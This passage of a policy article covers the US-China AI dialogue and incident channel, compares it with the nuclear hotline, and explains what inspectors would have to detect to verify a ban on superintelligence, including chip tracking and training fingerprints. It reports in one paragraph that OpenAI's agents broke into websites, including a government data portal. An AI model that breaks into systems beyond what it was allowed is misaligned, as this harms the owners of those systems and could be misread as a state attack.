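A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering" and calling for countries to work together. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook for AI. According to WYSO, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

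Less than two weeks later, the two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, each side published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council called these an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text didn't use the term.

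The dialogue is about AI in general, despite its American name. Neither text separates superintelligence from other AI or limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might think Washington had ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident wasn't deliberate.

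Bessent wanted the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. As of mid-November, public statements hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear whether a stolen model or a market crash caused by AI would count as an incident.

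Trump and Xi planned to discuss the idea again at the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in America's lead made him more willing to talk, but considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". On 30 November, Amodei praised the administration for its work with China, citing the September agreement.

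Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged both governments to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development. *America First Meets Safety First* recommends competing with China while cooperating on shared risks. The September agreement is a small step toward such cooperation. It helps governments react to an accident but gives laboratories no reason to slow down to prevent one.

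The nuclear hotline suggests how far such a step might lead. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That summer they agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, but they didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972. A nine-year wait would be too long if superintelligence is only a few years away.

Britain has reportedly proposed a wider compact among the G20. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which supply much of the chipmaking equipment. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, isn't a member.

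### What inspectors would have to detect

A narrow agreement would let companies in both countries sell AI but forbid them to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify this more easily than a general limit on military AI. They draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Otherwise, inspectors have to see so much that they learn a country's other secrets. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI in general meets neither condition, but that superintelligence meets both because it would need huge, recognisable data centres and no economy depends on it yet.

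This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2024, because laboratories now rely on their commercial models and chips for their own research. Inspectors would have to detect at least four kinds of breach, most of which resemble ordinary business.

| Breach | Possible evidence | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a hidden data centre | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales that don't match declared stocks | A private company's cloud service |
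| Training a forbidden model in a declared data centre | Records from the chips, network traffic, tests of the finished model | Training a permitted model or serving customers |
| Letting AI design its successor | Research records, interviews with staff | A coding assistant at work |
| Using a stolen or copied model | Whistleblowers, similar behaviour in tests | An independently developed product |

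Hidden data centres are easiest to catch while training needs a lot of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and might average 40% of that. To complete 10²⁶ operations, the level in California's law, in 100 days, a developer would need

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips,

where 8.64 × 10⁶ is the number of seconds in 100 days. With cooling, these would use about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and the power company. But if the computing power needed for the same ability fell to a third every year, about 1,100 chips would be enough after three years. They would use only 1.5 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of chips from the factory onwards, and the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall over time.

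In declared data centres, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing without reading customers' data. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to check that the record matched the fingerprints. This could reveal a large undeclared training run. It would be less useful against a laboratory that used a permitted model to do forbidden research, because the chips would be doing the same kind of work they do for a software company. Inspectors would need to visit the laboratory to detect that research.

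Inspectors would also have to find a breach quickly, because a laboratory would gain far more from a few months of cheating once AI research had accelerated. An agreement made before then could work with slower inspections than one made afterwards.

Both countries would have to accept equally intrusive inspections. Washington mostly worries about secret Chinese projects, but China would have at least as much to fear from cheating by American laboratories, which have far more chips. Chinese inspectors would want to see how Anthropic and OpenAI use their models internally, and these companies already restrict what American evaluators can see or publish. Washington would also be asking Beijing to declare all its chips while trying to stop it from buying more. In return for inspections, Washington could offer to sell China chips that report their location, if it was willing to overrule the military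 objection to such sales.
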